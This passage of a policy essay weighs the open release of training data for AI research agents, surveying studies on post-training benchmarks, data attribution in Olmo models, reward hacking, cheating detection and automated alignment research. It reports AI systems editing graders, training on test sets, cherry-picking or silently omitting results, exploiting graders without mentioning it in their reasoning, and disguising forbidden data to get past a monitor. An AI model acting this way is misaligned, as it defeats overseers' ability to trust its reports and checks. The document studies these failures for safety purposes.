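METR thinks research agents are probably the main cause of the speed-up, and Davidson attributes some of it to progress becoming easier, with reinforcement learning as an example. Better environments could have contributed to both, since research agents presumably learn part of their skill from research tasks. Greenblatt's claim about environments may still be right, but the faster progress makes it less safe to assume their effect is modest.

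### Other ways to get the same gain

A developer who can't get the data may be able to improve its agents in some other way. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well agents carry out post-training, gives some idea of how much other methods can achieve. The researchers gave each agent a base model, one that had not yet been post-trained, and asked it to raise the model's score on a particular test. The agent had ten hours and one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, and had to choose its own data and methods without any starter code. The final score is an average over four base models and seven tests, according to Epoch AI's summary of the benchmark.

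Scores have risen quickly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in a 2026 issue of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI 468*, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9% in September 2025 and that Opus 4.6 had the top score of 23.2% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Opus 5 later reached 34.1% without any special harness.

The start-up Intology then ran Opus 5 inside Locus, its software for turning language models into research agents, and scored 44.7%. Locus added 10.6 percentage points, about the same as the gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.6, and put Opus 5 ahead of Fable 5, which scored 41.8%. Intology wrote that the benchmark's creators had verified the results and checked them for cheating.

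More computing power also helped. On an extended version of the benchmark without the limit of one processor for ten hours, Locus scored 51.6% using over 4,000 H100-hours. This beat the official post-trained version of a small Qwen model, which was made by people. GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 42.7% on the extended version, close behind Opus 4.8 at 44.3%. Because the rules changed, the difference between 44.7% and 51.6% does not cleanly measure how much the extra computing power helped.

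A well-funded group can get sizeable gains without research-task data, but the data may still add to them. In *Frontis-MA1*, training raised the score on NatureBench Lite well beyond what a better harness had already achieved. Other routes reduce the counterfactual effect of an open release only when they replace the data, and a developer with both a good harness and good data may do better than one with either alone.

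### Concentrated power and the race

One argument for openness is that private data helps a few companies stay ahead. In August 2025, Prime Intellect launched a public site for sharing training environments (*Environments Hub*, 2025). The company complained that start-ups were building environments to sell exclusively to a handful of large labs. It argued that if good environments stayed expensive and closed, open models would fall further behind and the large labs would entrench their lead. Research automation makes this more worrying, because a company with better research agents can use them to build still better ones.

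Prime Intellect has a commercial interest in this argument, since it offers training infrastructure to the people who would use open environments. The evidence for the argument is mixed. Some deals are exclusive, but sellers also supply several labs at a quarter or a fifth of the exclusive price, and a funded start-up could afford a useful collection. Prime Intellect itself says the biggest barrier for new companies is the infrastructure and the cost of training and running models at scale, which a free dataset would do little to reduce.

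A steady supply of open environments would help outsiders more than a single release. Over 30 researchers and companies contributed environments during the site's first week of private testing. Prime Intellect also invited proposals for machine learning tasks, including one based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. If projects like this keep growing, any one developer's decision to publish its data will matter less to outsiders.

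The opposing worry is that open data could erode the lead of a developer that is more cautious than its rivals. That lead gives the developer time to test models, fix problems or slow down without being overtaken. IFP proposed, as one policy aim, extending the US lead in AI to give the country more time to manage the risks of automated research. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show that at least one leading company withholds information that could speed up its rivals, although a company that cared only about profit might do the same.

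A lead helps safety only if the leader uses some of it for safety. *Racing to Ruin*, a theoretical paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia that Clark summarises, models when competitors stop. Two firms develop a technology, and the further they take it, the more likely they are to cause a disaster that destroys both firms' future profits. Each firm can stop but does not know whether its rival is rational enough to stop in response. When trust is low, both firms race until the disaster happens. When trust is intermediate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both stable outcomes. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

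Learning about a rival's progress sooner does not always help in this model. A firm that will quickly learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and see, and if both wait, neither stops. Clark's summary doesn't cover leads or data releases, but it suggests that a leader who distrusts its rivals might keep racing however large its lead. Withholding data would then add little safety. The model also assumes that a disaster ruins both firms, so a follower's progress can be dangerous even when the frontier doesn't move.

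How much of its lead a leader would lose from a release depends on the same inputs as before. A follower that works 5% faster for four months gains 0.2 months, or about six days, which would hardly matter to a leader that is several months ahead. A follower that works 20% faster for a year gains 2.4 months, which could be a large part of that lead. The leader would lose less if it also sped up.

The concentration argument and the race argument both assume that the data would make a real difference to developers who are behind. If a release would help them do only slightly better than they would without it, it would not spread power or shrink anyone's lead much. If it would help them a lot, people who agree on how much can still disagree about release, because some are more afraid of a few companies controlling AI and others are more afraid of careless competitors catching up.

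### Why the pipeline may matter more than its output

Published tasks lose value as models learn to solve them. A generation pipeline can make new ones, and it may improve when its user switches to a stronger model. In Replica's pipeline, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finds the plots of results in a paper and the edges of each plot, and a checking step repairs mistakes. The software then permanently removes the figure, and the missing figure becomes the task. Falck and colleagues got 310 training and test tasks from 100 papers. At the same rate, 10,000 papers would give about 31,000 tasks, which would cost $6.2 million to buy even at $200 each. Less famous papers might give worse tasks, but there are a great many papers to use.

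*Scientist World* automates more of the work. One agent tries to reproduce a paper's central result, and later agents audit and extend the saved work. They leave a working setup in which another agent can try to improve on the result, and no human takes part.

The same approach works outside AI research. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes agents that build imitation websites and apps for training models to use computers. An imitation mail program can start with an empty inbox, a project near its deadline or a large backlog, and each starting point can support different tasks and graders. Someone with the underlying software can keep making these variations, which are hard to make from the finished tasks alone.

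Publishing a dataset gives other developers that dataset sooner, while publishing a good pipeline also lets them get substitutes for many later datasets sooner. A developer who releases the pipeline today may achieve very little by withholding a similar dataset next year.

This holds only if the pipeline makes good tasks. In 2025, Greenblatt thought AI systems would struggle to build high-quality environments mostly on their own. He guessed they would first need to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time, which he expected in maybe three years. Kinniment and colleagues have since found that models are improving rapidly at skills relevant to AI research, which could bring that date forward. In an April 2026 update, Greenblatt was still unsure how well AI could do this work, because it is hard to verify that an environment is sound and unclear how much flawed ones harm training. A small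 set of tasks checked by experts could therefore be worth more than a pipeline that produces thousands of broken ones.

Withholding the code may also achieve less than it seems to. Cai and colleagues describe each phase of their pipeline, and a capable team could rebuild much of it from that description. Once a developer has published a method in such detail, keeping the code private mostly just delays other teams while they write their own.

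## What can independent safety researchers do with open training data?

With open training data, safety researchers can find the examples that may have taught a model to cheat or give harmful advice, change them, and retrain the model to see whether it behaves better. Without the data, they can still question the model and, if its weights are public, examine its internals. That can show that the model misbehaves, but not which examples taught it to. To learn whether a model has learned to exploit its grader, researchers also need the training environment, so they can train the model with and without the loophole in the grader and compare the results.

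### Tracing behaviour to training examples

The fullest example is the use of Olmo 3 by Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes the Olmo language models along with their training data and code, described this work in September 2026. The Olmo 3 release includes the post-training data, the training recipes, a test suite, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved between stages of training.

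The work centres on Dolci, a collection of about 260,000 preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer trains the model to make the preferred responses more likely relative to the rejected ones. The model can learn any difference that tends to separate the two, including differences nobody meant to teach.

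Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict these lessons before training. They passed both responses in each pair through the model and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They then grouped related features into concepts, such as refusing a request, and grouped the pairs by topic. For one pair and one concept, the score is

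*u* = (features found only in the preferred response − features found only in the rejected one) / all features in the concept.

If a concept has ten features, and six appear only in the preferred response and one only in the rejected response, *u* is 0.5. The prediction for a topic is

Δ = mean *u* for pairs on the topic − mean *u* for all other pairs.

A large positive Δ for refusal means that the data favours refusal more strongly on this topic than elsewhere, so training should push the model towards refusing on this topic.

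The researchers then ran the training and measured what changed. Their predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much different concepts changed (R² = 0.9). A second version, which predicts changes on particular kinds of prompt, explained 58%, even though many of those kinds made up only about a thousandth of the data. Both checks used prompts from Dolci, so they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar prompts. The model was also Meta's Llama-3.1-8B trained on Ai2's data, not Olmo. But Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, got a similar result on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Using only the preference data, they predicted how DPO would change the model's values, with a rank correlation of 0.741. Safety-related values rose during supervised fine-tuning and then fell during DPO.

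Goodfire found the same kind of decline. DPO raised general test scores but made models comply with more harmful requests. The researchers traced part of this increase in compliance to individual preference pairs. In one, the user describes a fictional world without ethics and asks for help finding a drug dealer. The preferred response plays along and the rejected one refuses. Training also made models refuse fewer harmless requests, so some of the extra compliance was probably intended.

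The search also turned up behaviours that few people would think to test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a cluster of requests for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The preferred responses contained the scene, while the rejected ones were refusals, and the trained model readily wrote such scenes. Other clusters taught it to flatter people who asked nonsensical physics questions and to add links, almost always invented, to answers on sensitive topics. The trained model also got better at naming the benchmark a question came from, which could make later test results less reliable.

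Goodfire tried four ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted concept. The last column gives the results for the lost refusals, on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

| Fix | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Remove the examples that teach the concept | Can block a lesson but cannot strengthen its opposite |
| Reward shaping | Subtract a penalty from the training reward whenever a response shows the concept | The only fix that fairly consistently restored refusals of harmful requests without adding refusals of harmless ones |
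| Activation steering | Push the model's internal activity towards the concept during training, so that it has less to learn | Usually weaker, and dependent on which response in the pair received the push |
| Inoculation prompting | Ask for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt, then drop the request afterwards | No consistent improvement |

In reward shaping, the new reward is *r′* = *r* − *λs*, where *s* measures how strongly the response shows the concept and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Raising *λ* makes the model safer but somewhat reduces its general ability.

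The fixes worked less well on narrow behaviours. For the physics flattery, the fan fiction, the invented links and the benchmark recognition, the best fix reduced the behaviour on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the links, and even there it was partial. Bhalla and colleagues think these behaviours are too closely tied to others to remove separately. The fixes worked much better in a test with a known cause. The researchers had planted talk of goblins in the responses to 5% of the prompts, which made the model bring up goblins in about half its answers, and the fixes greatly reduced this.

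Goodfire's earlier study, *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), gives clearer numbers for what changing the data can achieve. Xiao and Aranguri studied OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model began to answer some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the new, compliant answers and the old refusals. They then ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference in activity between the preferred and rejected responses matched that average, changed the data, and repeated the training.

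| Change to the data | Fall in harmful answers | Side effects measured |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | None on mathematics, instruction following or refusal of harmless requests |
| Swap the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% | Small drop in mathematics |
| Remove data from the worst four of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% | No drop in mathematics |

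Ranking the full dataset cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a standard gradient-based method and $500 for having a language model read every pair. The fix that worked best also depended on a record of which model wrote each response.

### When removing examples does not help

Goodfire is building these methods into a product, and Ai2 has an interest in showing that its releases are useful. Because the Olmo data is public, other researchers were able to test the idea themselves, and it did not always work.

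Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, studied supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3 7B. They picked seven behaviours, such as bold formatting, left-leaning answers and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each, they used several methods to rank the training examples by likely influence, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model. For most behaviours, this did no better than removing the same number of examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained language about feelings or concerns being valid, yet removing the top-ranked 10% did not make the model use such language less. Stripping the bold marks from every example did not reduce the share of answers with bold text.

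Refusal was the main exception, which fits Goodfire's results. A model trained only on coding problems also showed most of the other behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that these behaviours belong to a general assistant persona that the model had learned before fine-tuning. If they are right, researchers will sometimes need data from earlier training stages, as well as post-training data, to explain a behaviour.

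Their experiment approximated the real training using 1% of the data and updating only a small set of added weights, so filtering might work better at full scale. It also covered a different stage of training from Goodfire's work. Still, someone who had read only the Goodfire studies would probably expect too much from filtering.

### Does learning to cheat make a model misbehave elsewhere?

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models that learned reward hacking in the company's coding environments later misbehaved in unrelated tests. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute wanted to study why, but did not have Anthropic's environments, the details of its post-training or Claude's weights. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) therefore rebuilt the experiment from open parts.

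Researchers used programming-contest problems and left three loopholes in the grader. In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In the other, the researchers first trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as fake blog posts and news articles, that described the loopholes. For Olmo 3, the second version started from a copy of the model saved before any post-training, and the researchers then taught it to follow instructions with 100,000 examples from Ai2's data.

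All four models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, learned to hack when the prompt described the loopholes. When only the documents described them, only the two Olmo models learned to hack.

The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The four Olmo runs that had learned from documents misbehaved in 5.7% to 12.8% of cases, averaged over six tests. Most of this came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague. Two runs of the same 7-billion-parameter model, differing only in random seed, scored 65% and 39% on it. The researchers also trained control models with the loopholes closed. The smaller Olmo control also became slightly more likely to misbehave, so hacking may not explain all of the increase in that model.

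The difference from Anthropic's more consistent result could come from the models, the environments or the earlier training. Outsiders cannot test these explanations one by one while Anthropic's versions stay private. Golechha and colleagues published their environments, documents and checkpoints, so other groups can at least start from those.

### What research trajectories reveal

Contest problems have fixed answers, but in AI research an agent can also mislead people by choosing what to report, and that choice is often visible only in its trajectory.

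In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems that carry out machine learning projects and write up the results. In one experiment, they secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. An honest method should then score no more than about 80% or 70%, so a higher score is a warning sign. One run scored 71% where the limit was 70%. The code showed that the system had tested itself on only part of the data, which its paper did not mention. In other runs, the systems made up their own datasets, sometimes without saying so.

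To check for cherry-picking, the researchers took five candidate results from each project and reversed their test scores, but left the training and validation scores unchanged. A sound procedure would still choose the same candidate, because the choice shouldn't depend on test data. Both systems tended to switch to whichever candidate now had the best test score.

Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to identify flawed projects. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, about as good as guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. The two systems are old, and current agents may make these mistakes less often, but readers still cannot see experiments that a paper leaves out.

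Logs help only if someone can find the relevant parts. *Aligning Autoresearch* includes HackBench, which tests whether language models can find cheating in the trajectories of research agents. Of its 169 trajectories, 41 contain natural hacks and 128 contain hacks that the Meta-led team planted. In some, the agent edits the grader to keep the best random seed instead of the average. In others, it trains on the test set, or returns dummy text to make a language model server look faster.

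The median trajectory has 264 commands, only one of which is a hack. The researchers scored each detector by F<sub>1</sub>, which combines precision (the share of flagged commands that really are hacks) and recall (the share of hacks that the detector flags):

F<sub>1</sub> = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best detector, Claude Opus 5, averaged 64.88 out of 100. Every trajectory in the set contains a hack, so the test does not measure how often a detector would wrongly flag a trajectory without one.

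Better detectors of cheating would also help people who train agents. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter agent model, warns that developers who keep only high-scoring trajectories may keep successful cheats as good examples. Outsiders could determine whether cheating produced the perfect image-classification scores in Cai and colleagues' study by reading the trajectories.

The agent's written reasoning is a less reliable guide to its behavior than its commands are. In some of Golechha and colleagues' runs, the larger Olmo model exploited the grader without mentioning the exploit in its reasoning.

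### Would partial access be enough?

A developer could give researchers much of this without publishing everything. METR (2025) released MALT, a labelled collection of agent transcripts on software and research tasks, with examples of reward hacking and deliberate underperformance. METR published 7,179 of its 10,919 transcripts and withheld those on non-public tasks, so that the tasks would remain usable as tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also thinks that publishing a representative subset can bring similar benefits to publishing everything. It points to SWE-bench, a coding benchmark with public agent transcripts. After someone discovered that agents could look up fixes in a project's version history, outsiders reviewed the transcripts to see how much this had affected the rankings.

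A sample can reveal common problems but often misses rare ones. The Occamy developers audited 4,352 trajectories and confirmed four hacks, all on the same task. A random tenth of those trajectories would miss all four about 66% of the time (0.9<sup>4</sup>). If the developer released a random tenth of the tasks instead, outsiders would miss the hacks 90% of the time. A topic that makes up a thousandth of Dolci has about 260 pairs, but a 1% sample would contain only two or three of them, too few to stand out as a cluster. Some problems also appear only as patterns across many records. DebugML reports that Meerkat, a system that searches large collections of trajectories for such patterns, uncovered widespread cheating by developers on a leading agent benchmark.

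Hosted access, in which researchers work on the developer's machines, would avoid the sampling problem. Goodfire could probably have done most of its work this way if it had been able to read individual examples, change the mixture and retrain. But the developer would decide who gets in and perhaps what they may publish. Rosser and Lee, who did most of their work during a training programme for AI safety researchers, did not need permission to use the Olmo data. A developer offering hosted access might have turned away two newcomers whose results could make its data look harder to fix.

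Purpose-built datasets are the cheapest substitute for real training data. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model with a deliberately hidden objective, along with the datasets, so that others could practise uncovering it. Researchers can use such material to test whether a method works when the right answer is known, but not whether it works on real data.

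Rosser and Lee ran into this problem. They first tried their methods on an artificial mixture of 6,000 harmless examples and 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. Training on such advice makes a model misbehave more widely. A language model judge picked out 97% of the bad examples, and removing the examples it selected cut the misbehaviour from 18.7% to zero. The same approach failed on most behaviours in the real Olmo data. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) adds that the way researchers generate artificial data can change their conclusions. Regenerating the training data for one artificial test model by a different process made the model's hidden behaviour harder to detect and changed the ranking of the training methods.

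Researchers can build detectors and study common failures with only samples or artificial datasets. They need the full dataset to find rare failures or to test whether a change to the data fixes the model, although hosted access to it might be enough.

### Ai2's case for full openness

Ai2's *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024) argues that outsiders who see only a closed model's answers can never really learn what knowledge it contains. Companies do their safety work mostly in private, and outsiders who find a flaw cannot see what happens to their report. The resulting fixes tend to correct one narrow behaviour at a time. Ai2 also thinks the problem is too big for any single institution, so it publishes data, code, training logs and checkpoints for anyone to use.

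Later work supports part of this argument. Ai2's staff built Dolci with care and still missed the problems that Goodfire found. Several groups have used the same release for purposes that Ai2 is unlikely to have planned. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes one such use, a study that estimates which training documents shaped the model's social reasoning. A developer who approved projects one at a time would probably get fewer unplanned uses and fewer results that contradict one another.

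The main reply is that lessons from small open models may not carry over to frontier models. Goodfire's largest model had 70 billion parameters, and frontier developers do not disclose their data, so outsiders cannot check how similar it is to the open data. More capable models may also fail in different ways. The Occamy developers attribute the hacks they found to faulty tasks and graders rather than to strategic deception by the model. A much more capable model might deceive people on purpose, and researchers would not learn much about that from trajectories in which it never happens.

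Dolci also differs from research-task data because it mostly teaches a model how to answer users. Goodfire's method needs pairs of better and worse responses. High- and low-scoring attempts at the same research task might serve as pairs, but reinforcement learning is still one of the areas Goodfire wants to cover next.

The methods might carry over even if the findings do not. A frontier developer could run Goodfire's analysis on its own private data. The harmful compliance in OLMo 2 was also stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one, so at least that problem did not lessen with size. For outsiders, though, the reply is mostly a reason to want better data. If safety researchers can learn too little from small models, they would learn most from the tasks and trajectories that train frontier research agents, and competitors would most like to have that same data.

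## Would a release speed up safety work as much as capability work?

Publishing good research-task data helps both safety researchers and capability researchers. Whether this makes AI safer depends partly on which kind of work speeds up more. Technology policy researchers have considered the same problem for other technologies, under the name of differential technology development.

Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and defines it as holding back dangerous technologies while accelerating those that improve safety. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, focus on timing. They use clean energy as their example, since it limits the damage from climate change by replacing dirtier technologies. They suggest that governments and funders look for similar opportunities to delay technologies that raise a risk and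 advance those that lower it.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg describes three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does at a power plant. Defensive technologies, such as seat belts, limit the harm it does. Substitutes, such as solar power, do the same job with less risk. For AI, he mainly has in mind alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He thinks disaster is likely if powerful AI arrives before anyone knows how to make it safe.

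### The argument against release

Applied to research-task data, the argument against open release has four premises:

1. AI will be much more dangerous if it reaches some level of capability before researchers finish the matching safety work.
2. At the current pace, capability will get there first.
3. A release would save capability researchers more months than it saves safety researchers.
4. The developer can judge this in advance, and keeping the data private would really change the timing.

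If all four are true, a release makes the dangerous period longer, and the developer has a reason to withhold the data. Someone who accepts that safety is behind can still favour release by arguing that it would save safety researchers more months than it would save capability researchers.

Sandbrink and colleagues say the approach is practical only when people can anticipate a technology's effects and influence its timing, and they find both are sometimes possible. Sandberg gives an example in which people failed to anticipate the effects. In the 1960s, Pyotr Ufimtsev worked in the Soviet Union on surfaces that do not reflect radar. He was told that the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop the stealth bomber.

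Sandberg thinks a technology's risks are easier to predict when they follow from its defining features, and hardest to predict when the technology is general-purpose. Research-task data partly fits both cases. Its defining feature is that it trains AI systems to do AI research, so a speedup in AI research would be unsurprising. But an agent with that skill can work on almost anything, including safety.

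Older writing on openness tended to treat data as one of the safer things to share. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, argued that data and papers are less dangerous than code because code is hard to reconstruct from them. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, noted that many datasets are useful mainly for one application and don't help much in developing the technology itself. Neither point fits research-task data well, because the environments contain working code and their application is AI development.

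### A worked example

Suppose capability work needs 24 more months to reach a dangerous level and the matching safety work needs 30, a shortfall of six months. The table shows how the shortfall changes if a release makes some of this work 1.1 times as fast.

| What speeds up | Capability ready (months) | Safety ready (months) | Shortfall (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.0 | 30.0 | 6.0 |
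| All capability and safety work | 21.8 | 27.3 | 5.5 |
| All capability work and half the safety work | 21.8 | 28.6 | 6.8 |
| Safety work only | 24.0 | 27.3 | 3.3 |

An equal speed-up slightly reduces the shortfall, because safety work takes longer and so saves more months. But if half of the 30 months of safety work can't go any faster, the other 15 months shrink to 13.6. Safety researchers then save 1.4 months while capability researchers save 2.2, so the shortfall grows.

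We can also work out how much of the safety work has to benefit. If a share *f* of it speeds up by the same factor *k* as capability work, then

shortfall = 30 × (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*) − 24/*k*.

This is less than six months when *f* is greater than 24/30, or 80%. The factor *k* drops out, so the threshold is the same for any speed-up. One dataset is very unlikely to make the whole field 10% faster for two years, but if the speed-up were tiny, its effect would be tiny but in the same direction.

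In this example, someone who opposes release because of timing has to believe that more than a fifth of the safety work would not speed up, or that most of it would speed up less than capability work. The threshold depends on how far behind safety work is. If safety work needed 48 months, the shortfall would shrink as long as more than half of that work sped up.

The example leaves out preparations that run on calendar time. Bostrom points out that faster AI progress gives institutions and international coordination less time to improve. Suppose a law addressing the danger takes effect in month 26. Without the release, the danger begins in month 24, two months before the law applies. If the release speeds up safety and capability work equally, the danger begins in month 21.8 and 4.2 months pass without the law, even though the total shortfall is shorter.

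A release could also affect whether the leading developer can wait for safety work to finish. Bostrom imagines a safety measure that takes six more months to build and test once the rest of an AI system works. Only a developer with a long enough lead could wait that long. If a release mostly helps developers who are behind, it could cut the wait from 6 months to 5.5 but shorten the lead by more than half a month, leaving the leader less able to pause.

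### Would outsiders mostly help with safety?

Bostrom gives two reasons to expect safety work to gain less from openness than capability work. Safety researchers already share much of their work, so further openness would change less for them. Safety work may also be harder to divide among many scattered people.

The claim about sharing is weaker for research-task data than for papers. Safety researchers may publish their methods freely, but they cannot share environments and trajectories that belong to frontier companies. They start with about as little of this data as capability researchers outside those companies do.

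A common argument for openness is that outsiders cannot make a secret system safer. Bostrom first responds that they can't make it more capable either, so openness seems to favor neither. He then suggests two reasons safety might still gain more. People fool themselves more easily about their AI's safety than about its capability, because they get more objective feedback on capability, and outside critics could correct their optimism about safety. Safety is also a public good, so outsiders may care about it more than a company's own staff do.

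The work on Ai2's open data fits the point about optimism, since outsiders found problems that a careful developer had missed. But we can't infer from it how much capability researchers gained from the same data. Outsiders may also prefer capability work, which Bostrom says might be more fun or a better way to show off one's skill. He adds that outside help could dilute an unusually safety-minded developer's focus on safety, though he warns that most groups will think they are unusually safety-minded.

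Training data for research agents could speed up capability work more than safety work, because capability results are easier to grade. Reinforcement learning needs a grader, and a developer can more easily write one that measures a model's training speed than one that detects deception. Safety work often lacks objective feedback, which makes outside critics valuable but also makes it harder to train agents to do safety work.

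### What agents can do when safety is measurable

Some safety work does have a usable score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 on this kind of work. The agents had to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, one at a time, in small open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the model and posted the result where all five agents could see it. The agents could not use test data or copy a stronger model's answers.

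Three to five benchmarks measured each kind of misbehaviour. On each one, the score was

share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

The researchers combined these with a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers together before taking a root. A method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero overall, so an agent could not succeed by improving only one. The table gives the best result for each kind of misbehaviour.

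| Misbehaviour | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it has reason to know are false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
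| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The top method for each kind also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, though those models had at most 14 billion parameters.

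Some of the models may have become safer partly by becoming less useful. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. All had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours to develop a method, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. The researchers implemented each idea and trained the target model with it three times. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours.

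The agents had an advantage because they learned from about 150 scored attempts per problem, while the people submitted an idea and never saw a result. Luck will also somewhat inflate the best of 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and suggest that people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine them. That seems a fair reading. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person, so even a mediocre automated searcher could be useful.

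The agents did about as well in 30 runs that began with a human idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. This suggests that better research agents could speed up measurable safety work without waiting for scarce experts to supply ideas.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten problems at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet could change the model only by writing training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it brought the model's alignment score to 65%, using about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. Sonnet was optimising for the same automated audit that produced these scores, so the result is weak evidence about problems outside the audit.

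An earlier Anthropic project is a reason for caution about scaling up. Agents far outperformed two human researchers at training a strong model with a weaker model as its teacher, at a cost Anthropic put at about $18,000. But The Decoder reported that the gains then disappeared in production.

### The safety work that is hard to grade

Chen and colleagues chose these ten problems because public benchmarks could measure success and because human time limited the slow cycle of proposing and testing fixes. They also considered this work relatively safe to automate, because an objective benchmark reduces the risk of an agent misleading the person who judges its work.

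Those are good reasons for choosing an experiment, but they also mean the results come from the part of safety research best suited to agents. The researchers contrast it with scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check) and with getting a model to reveal what it knows. In both, a convincing wrong answer can look much like a right one. An agent also cannot improve its score on a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has discovered yet.

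Some safety problems can be measured, but only slowly. With 30-minute training runs, five agents could try 150 methods within two days. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked for three days, the same five agents would need 90 days for 150 attempts, even with no gaps between attempts. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get.

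Capability research also has ungraded parts, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. IFP notes that gains on checkable tasks might not transfer to messier ones, which would slow capability progress too. The timing argument therefore depends on how the two fields differ in this respect. In the worked example, the shortfall grows if all capability research speeds up and more than a fifth of safety research does not. If a fifth of capability research also gained nothing, the shortfall would grow only if more than 36% of safety research gained nothing.

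No one has measured these shares. The ungraded part of safety research seems likely to be larger, because the most worrying failures are rare, slow or deliberately hidden. A grader that misses them may also reward an agent for hiding them. Even on these fairly well-guarded tasks, the researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of those agents reran the same method hoping for a lucky score, but some disguised forbidden training data to get it past the monitor.

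### Can the choice of tasks favour safety?

A developer might try to favor safety work by publishing only safety-related tasks, such as testing models for deception, and withholding tasks that involve making training faster. The more research skill transfers from one topic to another, the less effective this would be.

There is a strong case that skill at capability research transfers well to safety research. In Chen and colleagues' study, Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model, did useful safety research in a suitable environment without any extra training. The work involves reading the literature, picking a training method, building a small dataset, fine-tuning a model and checking the score. Agents on PostTrainBench do much the same to raise a model's capabilities. Someone could turn the study's published code into a capability environment by replacing the deception benchmarks with mathematics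 problems. Faraday, which was trained on replicating machine learning papers, also outscored two frontier models on most of its held-out tasks from other sciences.

If skill is this general, an agent trained on safety tasks will work on whatever its owner wants. A developer who cares about the balance between safety and capability work would do more by choosing who gets the data, or by helping safety researchers pay for computing power, than by choosing which topics the data covers. IFP's pacing proposal takes the same approach, as it would steer resources from risky automated research towards safety.

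The case for choosing topics carefully is stronger when researchers use the data as a tool than when they train an agent on it. A well-made set of deception tests is immediately useful for reducing deception but does little to help someone train a model faster. Good sets also take work to build. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark. They also found that improving a model on only one benchmark did not produce a general fix.

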